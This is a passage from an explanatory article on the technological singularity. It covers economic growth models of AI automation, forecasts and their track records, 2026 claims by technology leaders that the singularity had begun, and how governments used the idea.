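| 99 percent | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1 million times |
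| 100 percent | infinite | infinite | infinite |

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Infinite software would then make the country about 1 percent richer, and infinite amounts of all the mental work people do would make it about 19 percent richer. With σ at 0.75, infinite mental work would more than triple output. Economists have estimated σ only from fairly small past changes, so the lower rows do little more than illustrate the logic.

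In the formula, displaced workers also stay idle. If they all took up the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, the gain from automating mental work would be about 48 percent instead of 19 percent. But a software engineer would need time to retrain as an electrician, so the real figure would depend partly on how quickly people could make such changes.

Even a few tasks that only people can do eventually hold growth back. Jones and Tonetti's examples include running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building, and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If such tasks made up 5 percent of the economy, output would rise a great deal as machines took over the rest, but growth would then fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5 percent. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that the temporary gains would still be enormous.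 At σ = 0.3, a 3.6-fold rise in output spread over 20 years means growth of 6.6 percent a year, more than three times the historical rate.

Automating every task changes the outcome because, as in Binder's robot economy, the number of workers no longer limits growth. Doubling the number of machines then doubles output, including the output of new machines. As the machines also improve, growth speeds up until land, energy or raw materials run short. *Explosive growth from AI automation* puts the chance of explosive growth this century at about even if automation is nearly complete, and warns against high confidence either way.

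### How slowly an explosion could start

Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation produces new ideas, which produce more automation. If machines keep improving at the pace typical of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth nears 10 percent by 2040 and income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In an update Jones presented in May 2026, growth in the fast case reaches 13 percent by 2040.

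Neither case is a firm forecast. The fast one starts too high, with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the historical rate. The slow one depends on an unusual measurement, in which Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT how many tasks American industries had automated over the decades. Using the same data, they find that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate was twice the true rate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

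In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to how seriously they take weak links. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, Bayesian Investor (2026) expects automation to come sooner than Jones assumes, and therefore predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

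Weak links delay the benefits of AI, but Jones thinks they may make the harm come sooner. Someone who uses AI to hack the financial system has to break only one link. Society could therefore change quickly for the worse, long before economic growth accelerated.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus defined the singularity as growth above 20 percent a year and tested whether the economy was moving in that direction. He argued that the key question is how easily computers and information can replace other inputs, especially people. If an airline cuts its pilots from two per plane to one, output per pilot doubles, and if it then removes the last pilot, output per pilot becomes infinite.

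| What he measured | What should happen before a singularity | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ease of replacing labour with capital | An elasticity above 1 | Unclear |
| Productivity growth | It speeds up | Failed |
| Share of income that goes to owners of capital | It rises towards 100 percent | Passed, but about a century away |
| Capital relative to output | It rises faster and faster | Failed |
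| Computers and software as a share of all capital | It rises | Passed, but over a century away |
| Productivity outside the computer industry | It speeds up, if official figures miss the gains from computers | Failed |

Some accounts, including Futurism's, count seven tests, but the number of passes is still two. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, and he kept that conclusion in the version he published in 2021. Both versions came out before ChatGPT.

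In one of his tests, Nordhaus calculated that growth would start to accelerate once capital's share of income passed 80 percent. In Jones and Tonetti's figures for American business, that share rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023. At that pace, reaching 80 percent would take almost another hundred years, which is close to Nordhaus's original answer.

A straight-line projection can't settle the matter, however, because people who expect a singularity think the trend will accelerate. Nordhaus's tests are better at detecting an acceleration that has begun than at predicting one. A commenter in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, also objected that he relied on a small amount of fairly recent data and a model with strong built-in assumptions about technology.

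### Three sets of forecasts

In September 2026, the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published a model of the US economy up to 2030. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets out three scenarios, but does not call any of them a prediction or assign them probabilities. It assumes that without AI, growth would be 2 percent, unemployment would be 3.8 percent and workers would receive 60 percent of income.

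| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of human work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work people actually use AI for | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work that it does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
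| Workers' share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Chad Jones co-wrote both this paper and the one with growth of 2.5 percent in 2075. The huge gap between their growth figures therefore comes mostly from different assumptions about how much AI people will use, and how soon, rather than from rival schools of economics.

Even the extreme scenario is not a singularity. In it, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, because research still has physical bottlenecks. Nearly all the growth comes from AI taking over office work that people do today, and companies can automate that work only once. Korinek and colleagues describe their estimate of AI's effect on innovation as a likely minimum, because they leave out advances in robotics and their equations can't produce a research explosion.

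The social change would still be severe. In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five people from management, professional, sales and office jobs is out of work, and wages in those jobs are 11.5 percent lower than without AI. Wages in other jobs, such as construction, are about a third higher because those workers are scarce. Total pay is almost the same as without AI, so almost all the extra income goes to owners of capital. Transferring about 9 percent of GDP to office workers would make up their losses, but no country has made transfers that large in response to new technology.

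Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected from AI and put the answers into the model. The median result was GDP growth of 5.3 percent, close to the substantial scenario. Opinions varied widely, and about 30 percent of respondents thought AI would save no time on tasks suited to it.

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from the research organization RAND, compares a world in which AI tools only assist people with one in which AI agents can replace them. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, each with different assumptions. Economic growth averaged 2.0 percent a year with tools and 5.8 percent with agents. The median for agents was lower, at 4.6 percent, because a few runs with explosive growth raised the average.

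Agents do better largely because of how Sytsma set up the comparison. In it, the number of human workers grows slowly, while companies can make more agents by buying computers, and each agent counts as one to ten workers. He calls many of the key assumptions speculative. For example, the number of agents a given amount of computing can support varies a thousandfold between runs. He also assumes that developers have made the agents safe and that the change costs nothing. His results are useful for showing how much companies and governments might gain by replacing people, but not for estimating how likely that is.

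In June 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published Wynne and Derr's *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, which charts US GDP per person from 1870, with several lines running on to 2050. In one hypothetical scenario, GDP per person rises steeply after a "benign" singularity, in which machines can produce everything. In another, it falls to zero because machines have caused human extinction. Wynne and Derr wrote that there was little evidence for giving either much weight. They preferred a scenario in which AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for ten years, which would make GDP per person only a few thousand dollars higher in 2050.

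The political scientist Richey objected in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug* that the two lines had no model or data behind them and were "simply stories with axes". He thought a central bank gave the singularity undeserved credibility by drawing it. He has a point about the chart, because invented lines look more solid next to 150 years of real data, and people often share a chart without the text around it. But he goes too far in saying the bank had caught the "singularity bug", since Wynne and Derr plainly told readers not to expect either outcome.

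### How quickly people adopt AI

All of these forecasts depend on *diffusion*, the spread of a technology from invention into ordinary use. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, however quickly its abilities improve. They also class electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

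"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of new AI methods from the making of useful products, the decision to use them, and the reorganization of work around them. Each step has its own limit on how fast it can happen. Factory owners who switched to electricity often began by replacing the steam engine with one large motor and keeping the old shafts and belts. The big gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

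Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool that hundreds of US hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it, it missed two-thirds of the cases. After failures like that, hospitals and regulators have good reason to demand evidence before they trust the next system.

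The best reply is that AI could help with its own adoption. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign a factory, an AI agent can rewrite a company's old software, train its staff and write instructions for other agents. A company might also take on a sufficiently capable agent much as it hires a remote worker, without reorganizing first. AI can also speed up AI research without spreading anywhere else, because AI companies are the first to use their own models. Claude already speeds up research at Anthropic. "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology", a 2025 response to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes a broader case against their view.

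This reply is strong for software and other work that people do entirely on computers. It is much weaker where the law requires a human signature, where someone has to accept liability, or where the work is physical. The evidence so far also favors Narayanan and Kapoor. US Census Bureau surveys cited by Korinek and colleagues found that 18 percent of American firms used AI in late 2025, or 32 percent if larger employers count for more. Even those firms used it for only some of their work.

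### What the economy showed by late 2026

Korinek and colleagues' estimates help explain why AI's effect is hard to see in GDP and productivity data. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of human work and that people used it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4 percent of all work. If each use made the work 35 to 57 percent more productive, AI would have raised economy-wide productivity by only 0.25 to 0.4 percent since 2024. A gain that small is hard to distinguish from the ordinary ups and downs of a few years. In May 2026 Jones still described American growth as "always 2% per year".

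The job figures were also close to normal, though not especially strong. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) put unemployment at 4.0 percent and reported that hiring had stalled. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) gave Goldman Sachs's count of 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. American employers lay off more than a million people in an ordinary month, so this is a tiny share, although companies may not always give the real reason. Goldman also estimated that building data centres had pushed construction employment 319,000 above its trend, so this work may by then have created more jobs than companies said AI had eliminated.

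AI's effects on employment could still grow, even if they are weak now. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* warns that lasting effects would probably take years to appear in the data. AI's effects are also hard to separate from those of other causes, such as tariffs or over-hiring during the pandemic.

AI's economic effects should appear early in software, and two 2026 studies found that it had increased the amount of code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes proposed per person doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match, according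 to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

Weak links would produce a gap like this. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and the other steps in releasing software took as long as before, a 30 percent increase in releases would mean that coding had taken only about 36 percent of the time. Developers also have to decide what to build, review and test the code, and get it approved. The flat downloads suggest a further limit, since people have limited time to try new programs, and a program nobody uses adds little to the economy.

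Korinek and colleagues say the muted effects fit both a modest future and the early stage of an extreme one. Their three scenarios barely differ before 2028, so late-2026 data can't show which is closest to the truth. The share of work that people do with AI may give an earlier clue. It was 1.4 percent in mid-2026, and by the start of 2030 it would have to reach 4 percent in the modest scenario and 30 percent in the extreme one.

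## Predicted dates and claims that the singularity has begun

By late 2026, the heads of several technology companies had announced that the singularity was under way, although the American economy still looked fairly ordinary. Their announcements fell close to dates that forecasters had predicted decades earlier.

### Vinge's and Kurzweil's dates

In 1965 I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. That range has four years left. AI has already solved mathematical problems that no expert could solve, but it still falls short of professionals on most freelance projects, so whether Vinge's prediction comes true may depend on how many abilities a machine needs to qualify.

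Kurzweil predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. According to *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, a 2010 IEEE Spectrum article by the science journalist John Rennie, he has a $20,000 bet with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor that a machine will pass as human by 2029. Under their rules, three judges each question the machine and three people, spending two hours with each. Many neuroscientists and AI researchers thought Kurzweil's timetable highly unrealistic when the article appeared, but it looks much more plausible now.

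In his 2005 book, Kurzweil chose 2045 as the year in which the machine intelligence people create would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time of writing. He got the date by projecting how much computing a dollar would buy. A dollar now buys about a thousandth of what he projected, which at the doubling time he now uses would move the date to about 2058. Companies have made up some of the difference by spending far more on chips than he assumed.

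### How Kurzweil's predictions scored

Kurzweil points to his record as a reason to trust his dates. In an interview with Fortune (2017), he said that 86 percent of the 147 predictions he made in the late 1990s for 2009 had been correct. Other people who checked his predictions found that far fewer were correct.

| Who scored them | Predictions for | Number of predictions | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
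| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% |
| A separate group of volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% |

In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) organized the nine volunteers, who worked through the predictions in random order and rated each from true to false. Of their ratings, 42 percent were true or weakly true, 46 percent were false or weakly false, and the rest were undecided. The separate group gave harsher ratings, but its figure is less reliable because its members chose which predictions to rate.

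All the 2009 scores are for predictions in one book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and even the number of predictions in it is disputed. One passage forecasts intelligent roads for long-distance travel and adds that local roads will still be mostly conventional. A volunteer marked the claim about intelligent roads false and the one about local roads true, so the passage counted as one correct prediction out of two. Someone who treated it as a single prediction would probably mark it false.

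Leniency about dates explains little of the gap between Kurzweil's ratings of his predictions and those of Armstrong's volunteers. *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) rates 115 of the 147 predictions "entirely correct" and 12 more "essentially correct", meaning that he expected them to come true within a few years. Without those 12, his score is still 78 percent. The volunteers also allowed two extra years.

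Most of the gap comes from how generously people read the wording. Kurzweil had predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He counted this as correct because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and clipped iPods to their blouses. He defended a prediction about displays that project images onto the eye by saying that he had never said they would be common. He told Fortune that his forecast of self-driving cars by 2009 was "not completely wrong", since experimental ones existed.

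Reading predictions this way makes them easier to fulfil but less useful. Rennie notes that in 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010. If smartphones count as that disappearance, it had already happened by then, because people in the audience probably had them in their pockets.

The programmer Dan Luu scored a different list of Kurzweil's predictions, taken from Wikipedia, and found only 7 percent correct. Luu marks strictly, and gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10 percent. He thinks Kurzweil did poorly because he "rounds up" evidence to fit accelerating growth. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, when the real figure was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

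Even 42 percent is respectable for specific predictions made ten years ahead. Armstrong calls Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment", which seems fair. The 34 volunteers who rated his predictions for 2019 unanimously judged five to be false, all of them about convincing virtual reality or touch at a distance. A commenter on Armstrong's results noticed that Kurzweil did better on software than on hardware and biology, which is a reason to take his 2029 date for AI more seriously than his dates for brain links and longer lives.

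### Recent forecasts were mostly too low

Over a shorter period, most forecasters have instead underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd included his own forecasts, which were more bullish than most.

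| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

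The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem, but AI did so less than two years after the survey.

Bold predictions can fail even when typical ones are too cautious. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks some of the most prominent public forecasts about AI, and by September only one of the five it had settled had come true. The misses include Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Amodei's that AI would write 90 percent of code that year. Five is a tiny sample, and the forecasts were chosen for their prominence. But Amodei's case fits well with Todd's rule that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six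 and 18. At Anthropic, AI's share of the code passed 90 percent in 2026.

Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The forecasts that failed were about what AI can do and how much money it makes. Showing that the singularity has begun requires evidence of changes in the wider society as well as in AI's abilities and revenue.

### The announcements of 2026

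Kahn quotes Elon Musk as saying in January, without a definition, that "we have entered the singularity". Sam Altman agreed in a podcast released on 25 July, saying "We're now, like, in the singularity" and that he and others used to talk about this moment at the lunch table "in a very not-serious way". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explains the word as a threshold at which AI can improve itself, but this is the reporter's explanation, not Altman's. Altman had already written in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" that "we are past the event horizon".

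Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, opened a conference on 29 April 2026 by saying it was day 119 of the singularity. In Stripe's *Opening remarks and product keynote*, he admits he was being tongue in cheek, "but only a bit". On 19 August, he and two colleagues wrote to Stripe's investors that they had "decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity" and had run the company on that basis ever since. Axios' *Scoop* published the letter the same day. Kahn quotes them as announcing that "the world had entered the singularity", a bolder claim than the one they made. They had seen their business trends turn sharply upwards and decided to take the change seriously.

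Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most careful case that the singularity has begun on 17 October, in a lecture to economists, bankers and officials at the International Monetary Fund's meetings in Bangkok. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) describes the singularity as a time when AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up, and argues that 2026 brought convincing evidence that it has begun. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made the most modest claim, telling a Stanford podcast that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity", implying that the singularity itself is still ahead.

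All these speakers run businesses that benefit from excitement about AI, but they described different events. Collison meant a turn in business trends and Clark meant faster science. Two investors who work at Meta, both sympathetic to the idea, also differed in Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, recorded on 30 April. Friedman agreed that the singularity had started but called this "the slow part", because researchers still have to hold meetings, make decisions and sleep. He expected progress to speed up sharply once AI could improve itself. Gross replied that "we don't really know what a singularity is". The closest precedent he could think of was China's entry into the world economy.

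If past events count, the Industrial Revolution is a much better candidate than China. In a 2010 blog post, "The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone", the statistician Cosma Shalizi argued that it was the singularity and that it was over by the end of 1918. Technology grew exponentially and in ways that even geniuses failed to foresee. Railways and telegraphs overcame old limits of distance, and people's work, homes and beliefs changed radically. Markets and bureaucracies even served as vast inhuman systems that processed information and controlled people's lives.

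Shalizi was partly teasing, but his argument is hard to rebut for anyone who defines the singularity by how disorienting the change is. Industrialization raised economic growth from almost nothing for centuries to a percent or two a year. AI has not yet visibly changed America's growth rate of 2 percent. His argument is weaker under Vinge's definition, which requires minds greater than human ones. A market can set prices better than any person, but it cannot prove a theorem or design a better market.

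### Testing Stripe's evidence

Stripe's case is worth working through because its founders gave both a date and data. Their main evidence is the number of new businesses that launch on Stripe each month, which Collison said had begun a "parabolic rise" at the start of 2026. Stripe gave Kahn three more figures:

- Sign-ups rose 50 percent in a year, the largest jump in the company's history.
- The number of companies incorporated through Atlas, a Stripe service for setting up firms in Delaware, more than doubled.
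- The median new customer of 2026 earned 50 percent more than the median new customer of 2025 had at the same stage.

Something clearly changed, but part of the change may be Stripe's growing share of the market. According to the company's letter to investors, Atlas handles over a quarter of all Delaware incorporations. Suppose that Delaware now gets 100 new companies, 25 of them through Atlas, and that Atlas handled 12 or 13 a year earlier. The total rose by about 14 percent if as many founders used other services as before, but not at all if Atlas won its additional founders from rivals. The Collisons acknowledged a similar problem when they attributed their customers' growth partly to "selection effects", because innovative businesses are more likely to choose Stripe.

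The revenue figure doesn't show a break on 1 January either. SaaStr, a site for software founders, cited Stripe's previous annual letter as reporting that companies that joined in 2025 were growing about 50 percent faster than those that joined in 2024. The two measures are not identical, but if each year's newcomers do about 50 percent better than the last year's, the improvement is fast and steady, and it began before the date Stripe gives for the start of the singularity.

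Government data confirm that more people are starting firms, but suggest a less dramatic reason. Kahn cites a Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis of US Census Bureau figures, which found 20 percent more one-person firms since 2025 and little change in the number of larger ones. The institute credits AI agents, which let one person do work that used to require employees. This is a real effect of AI, but if ten people who would once have founded a company together each start their own, there are ten times as many firms and no more people working. Hiring had also stalled, so some of the new founders may have started firms because they couldn't find jobs.

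FT Alphaville, the Financial Times's finance blog, suggested instead that Stripe may be seeing "an epidemic of startups without customers" because chatbots flatter their users and never tell them that a plan is dumb. The higher median revenue counts against this, at least for the firms Stripe measured. However, AI companies are a growing part of Stripe's business, and a few more of them among each year's new firms could raise the median even if ordinary new firms did no better.

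Of the three senses of "singularity", this evidence best fits accelerating change, because tools that make it easier to found companies should lead to more tools. But a single jump is not acceleration. Collison's own chart shows another sudden and lasting jump in launches in 2020, when the pandemic pushed businesses online, and that one had nothing to do with superhuman intelligence.

A singularity in the event-horizon sense requires minds that make the future unpredictable. The Collisons wrote that the world was becoming harder to predict, but also that the global economy was clearly going to grow a great deal, and they listed the products they planned to sell to it. Executives who thought their models of the world had failed could not plan with such confidence. The number of new companies also has no bearing on whether AI is improving AI, as an intelligence explosion requires, except that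 their subscriptions help pay for the research.

So the Stripe data support a fourth, much weaker sense of "singularity", in which an industry has reached a turning point. FT Alphaville complained that the letter never explains what "the singularity" means and discusses it only in terms of company formation. It asked whether corporations were supposed to be the superintelligent beings, and whether the singularity was global or limited to North America. The Collisons had half conceded the point by calling the word "fuzzy" and "perhaps already overworked". A fuzzy word is good enough for a working assumption inside a company, which only needs to know that its customers are changing, but people can't date the start of the singularity until they agree on what it is.

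### Clark's evidence from science

Clark's evidence is closer to what his definition requires. He said that AI had supplied core insights for solutions to famous mathematical problems such as the Navier–Stokes problem and the Jacobian conjecture. He also said that biologists had used it to design viruses from scratch and to find drugs that are now in trials, and that it could increasingly operate laboratory equipment. Much of this came from the same few general models, so he argued that an improvement in one field was likely to spread to others.

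These examples show that AI can work at the frontier of science, but not that science as a whole is moving faster, which is what Clark means by the singularity. To show that, he would need to measure a rate, such as the number of important results per year or the time from an idea to a tested treatment. Mathematics has probably sped up already, since OpenAI alone released solutions to hundreds of open problems in October, but medicine has not, because trials still take years. Clark words his claim cautiously, saying he believes that the singularity has begun but that people should expect the pace of science to speed up "in the coming years".

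Clark's lecture, "Inside the Event Horizon", told policymakers what to prepare for, which would be pointless if they had already passed an event horizon. By his own estimate, the intelligence explosion had not started either. In a conversation that Wisdom of Crowds recorded in June 2026, he said that recursive self-improvement might arrive this decade and, when pressed, named 2028. Vinge, whom Clark quoted, expected greater-than-human intelligence to come first and rapid progress to follow from it. Clark dates the start of the singularity from the first signs that AI can contribute to that progress. This is defensible, but it allows the singularity to begin years before anything in Vinge's essay has happened.

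### What would settle a start date

Economists face a milder version of this problem with recessions. In the United States, a committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research uses several kinds of data to decide when each recession began, which usually takes many months. In December 2008, it announced that a recession had started in December 2007. Anyone dating the start of the singularity would need the same patience and would have to choose the measures before seeing the results.

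| Measure | Would support a start in 2026 | Would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New firms | Growth stays high in 2027 and reaches larger firms | Growth falls back after one year |
| Science outside mathematics | Tested results arrive faster in several fields | AI produces more candidates, but tests take as long as before |
| AI research | Each improvement makes the next one larger, with the same staff and chips | Progress slows when spending stops rising |
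| Short-term forecasts | Good forecasters get steadily worse | They learn from their errors and improve |
| Economic growth | It rises well above 2 percent and keeps rising | It stays close to 2 percent into the 2030s |

The row on forecasts tests the idea of an event horizon beyond which the future cannot be predicted, and the little evidence so far goes against it. Todd found two mistakes in his early forecasts. He had expected the faster progress since 2024 to slow down again, and he had misjudged how quickly benchmark scores rise once they leave the bottom of the scale. He corrected both by the end of 2025, and his forecasts became more accurate, which would not have happened if the world had already become unpredictable.

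Stripe's sign-up data could provide the earliest answer. If sign-ups jumped by half in January 2026 and then stayed level, they would be 50 percent higher than a year earlier in every month of 2026. Year-over-year growth would then drop to zero in January 2027, when the comparison would be with a month that already included the jump. If the rise is parabolic, growth will still be high at that point, a year after the singularity supposedly began.

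## How governments and policy advisers have used the idea

Government advisers were using parts of the singularity idea more than twenty years before company heads announced that the singularity had begun. They used it to ask for research money and to argue against bans. More recently, some people in the industry have used it to argue for slowing AI down. Hardly any officials adopted the whole idea, and only a few used the word "singularity". Most borrowed its goals, such as brain implants and longer lives, or its account of ever faster progress.

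### Converging technologies in America and Europe

In December 2001 the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce held a workshop on *converging technologies*, meaning nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules), biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, or NBIC. Cells, nerves and computer chips are all made of molecules, so better tools for handling molecules should help all these fields, and progress in each should speed up the others. The workshop's report, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002), edited by Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge, recommended making converging technologies a national research priority.

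The report predicted many of the same benefits as Kurzweil. It forecast direct links between brains and machines that would transform factory work, control cars and "ensure military superiority". One contributor imagined a new sense that would let people quickly absorb a book and have its contents ready for use. The report also predicted that "widespread consensus" on the ethics of genetic control would form along the way.

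The European Commission responded by appointing 25 experts, who worked for about half a year. In *Converging Technologies*, their rapporteur, the philosopher Nordmann (2004), defined such technologies as ones that "enable each other in the pursuit of a common goal". This definition makes the choice of goal part of the argument, because the fields do not supply one. "Improving human performance" was one goal already chosen, and a Norwegian researcher had proposed another, making waters produce more salmon. The group thought that public debate should help choose the goals.

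The group itself preferred engineering "for" the mind and body to engineering "of" them. It would rather fund a sensor that helps people look after their health than an implant that alters them. But it recognised that people who check themselves constantly may worry themselves ill, and that a visit to a doctor gives them attention that a sensor cannot. The group's 16 recommendations included a permanent body to watch the technologies' effects on society, social research alongside the engineering, and a strict separation between European research and military aims.

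In Entman's terms, the Europeans kept most of the American account of the cause but changed the judgment and the remedy. They were as sure as the Americans that converging technologies would shape daily life. According to the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, people came to see the Europeans' concept as the official EU approach, though some Commission staff who shaped the debate had quite different ideas.

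Choosing goals in public also has limits. One of the research programmes the group suggested would bring linguists and social scientists together with engineers to develop computers that understand ordinary language. Computers did learn to handle language, but mainly because private companies, most of them American, trained neural networks on huge amounts of text, and European voters had little say in that.

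### Kurzweil's testimony to Congress

Kurzweil presented his growth curves to the House Committee on Science on 9 April 2003, when it was considering a bill to fund nanotechnology research. The hearing was partly a response to a 2000 Wired article by Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. Joy argued that people should give up some lines of research because they could lead to engineered plagues, machines that copy themselves out of control, or robots more intelligent than their makers.

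Kurzweil (2003), in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, agreed that the dangers were real but argued that a broad ban was impossible. By his measurements, the length of a typical component shrank 5.6-fold every decade, so most technology would be nanotechnology by the 2020s. Tens of thousands of separate projects, each profitable on its own, were producing this change, so a government could not stop it by ending a single programme. It would have to end nearly all technology, which would take a totalitarian state. A weaker ban would drive the work underground and leave the expertise with the least responsible people.

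He therefore recommended spending much more on defences, especially antiviral drugs, and approving them faster. He also suggested devoting 3 to 5 percent of the nanotechnology budget to ethical, legal and social questions, as the Human Genome Project had done. He thought existing safety rules were enough for the nanoparticles already in use. He gave the committee his figure of 20,000 years of progress in one century and told it that human and machine intelligence would merge, though he did not use the word "singularity".

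Kurzweil made progress sound more inevitable than his own advice implies. He supported narrow bans, such as one on machines able to copy themselves in the natural environment, and such bans make sense only if people can choose which technologies to develop. His forecast that technology would shrink was also too broad, since chip components kept shrinking but most machines are about as big as they were in 2003. His advice on medicine has held up better because it did not depend on that forecast. When Covid-19 arrived, earlier vaccine research and faster official procedures helped get vaccines to the public within a year.

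### A fifth stage of nanotechnology

Joseph Kennedy, an economist on the staff of Congress's Joint Economic Committee, used the word "singularity" in the committee's 2007 study *Nanotechnology*. Roco had divided nanotechnology products into four generations, from stain-resistant cloth before 2005 to devices designed atom by atom by 2020. Kennedy added a fifth, "The Singularity (2020 and beyond)".

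He introduced it by claiming that "every exponential curve eventually reaches a point where the growth rate becomes almost infinite." That would be true of hyperbolic growth, but an exponential curve grows at a constant percentage rate.

Kennedy did not fully commit to the forecast. He attributed it to "some observers" and listed the assumptions it required: that competition would keep driving technology forward, that computers would start making discoveries too complex for people, and that technology could solve most of today's problems. He also expected daily life to change much more slowly than science. He noted that companies had taken over a decade to go from replacing their typewriters to reorganizing their supply chains around the internet.

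His recommendations in the study were modest, given that he foresaw a society "incomparably different" from his own. He wanted manufacturers to label products that contain nanoparticles, such as sunscreen, and to give the Food and Drug Administration the results of their safety tests. He favoured more research on health risks, which the government said it was funding at about $35 million a year. He opposed the moratorium on nanoparticle products that the environmental group Friends of the Earth had called for. These recommendations would make equal sense without the fifth stage, the singularity, which mainly served to make delay look more harmful.

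Friends of the Earth wanted companies to address the effects of nanotechnology on society before selling it. Kennedy replied that many of these effects are unknowable in advance, because each technology works in combination with many others. This is a fair objection to demanding a complete forecast. He also said that any attempt to manage the effects through politics was "almost certain to do far more harm than good", but nobody can be almost certain of that if the effects are unknowable.

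### The White House sets the singularity aside

The Obama administration discussed the idea in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council described how AI might design better AI until machines quickly became far more intelligent than people, a scenario it said was called an "intelligence explosion" or "singularity". It added in a footnote that this was far from certain and that machine intelligence might instead keep rising gradually, even after passing the human level.

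The council concluded that fears about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified. The council recommended dealing with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, and paying for research on longer-term ones.

The public comments the White House had invited varied widely, as MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* shows. A group of AI specialists in the Association for Computing Machinery wrote that a technological singularity was decades away and might never happen. Manuel Beltran of Boeing worried more about brain emulation, which he thought would let the smartest and richest people multiply their influence by running copies of themselves.

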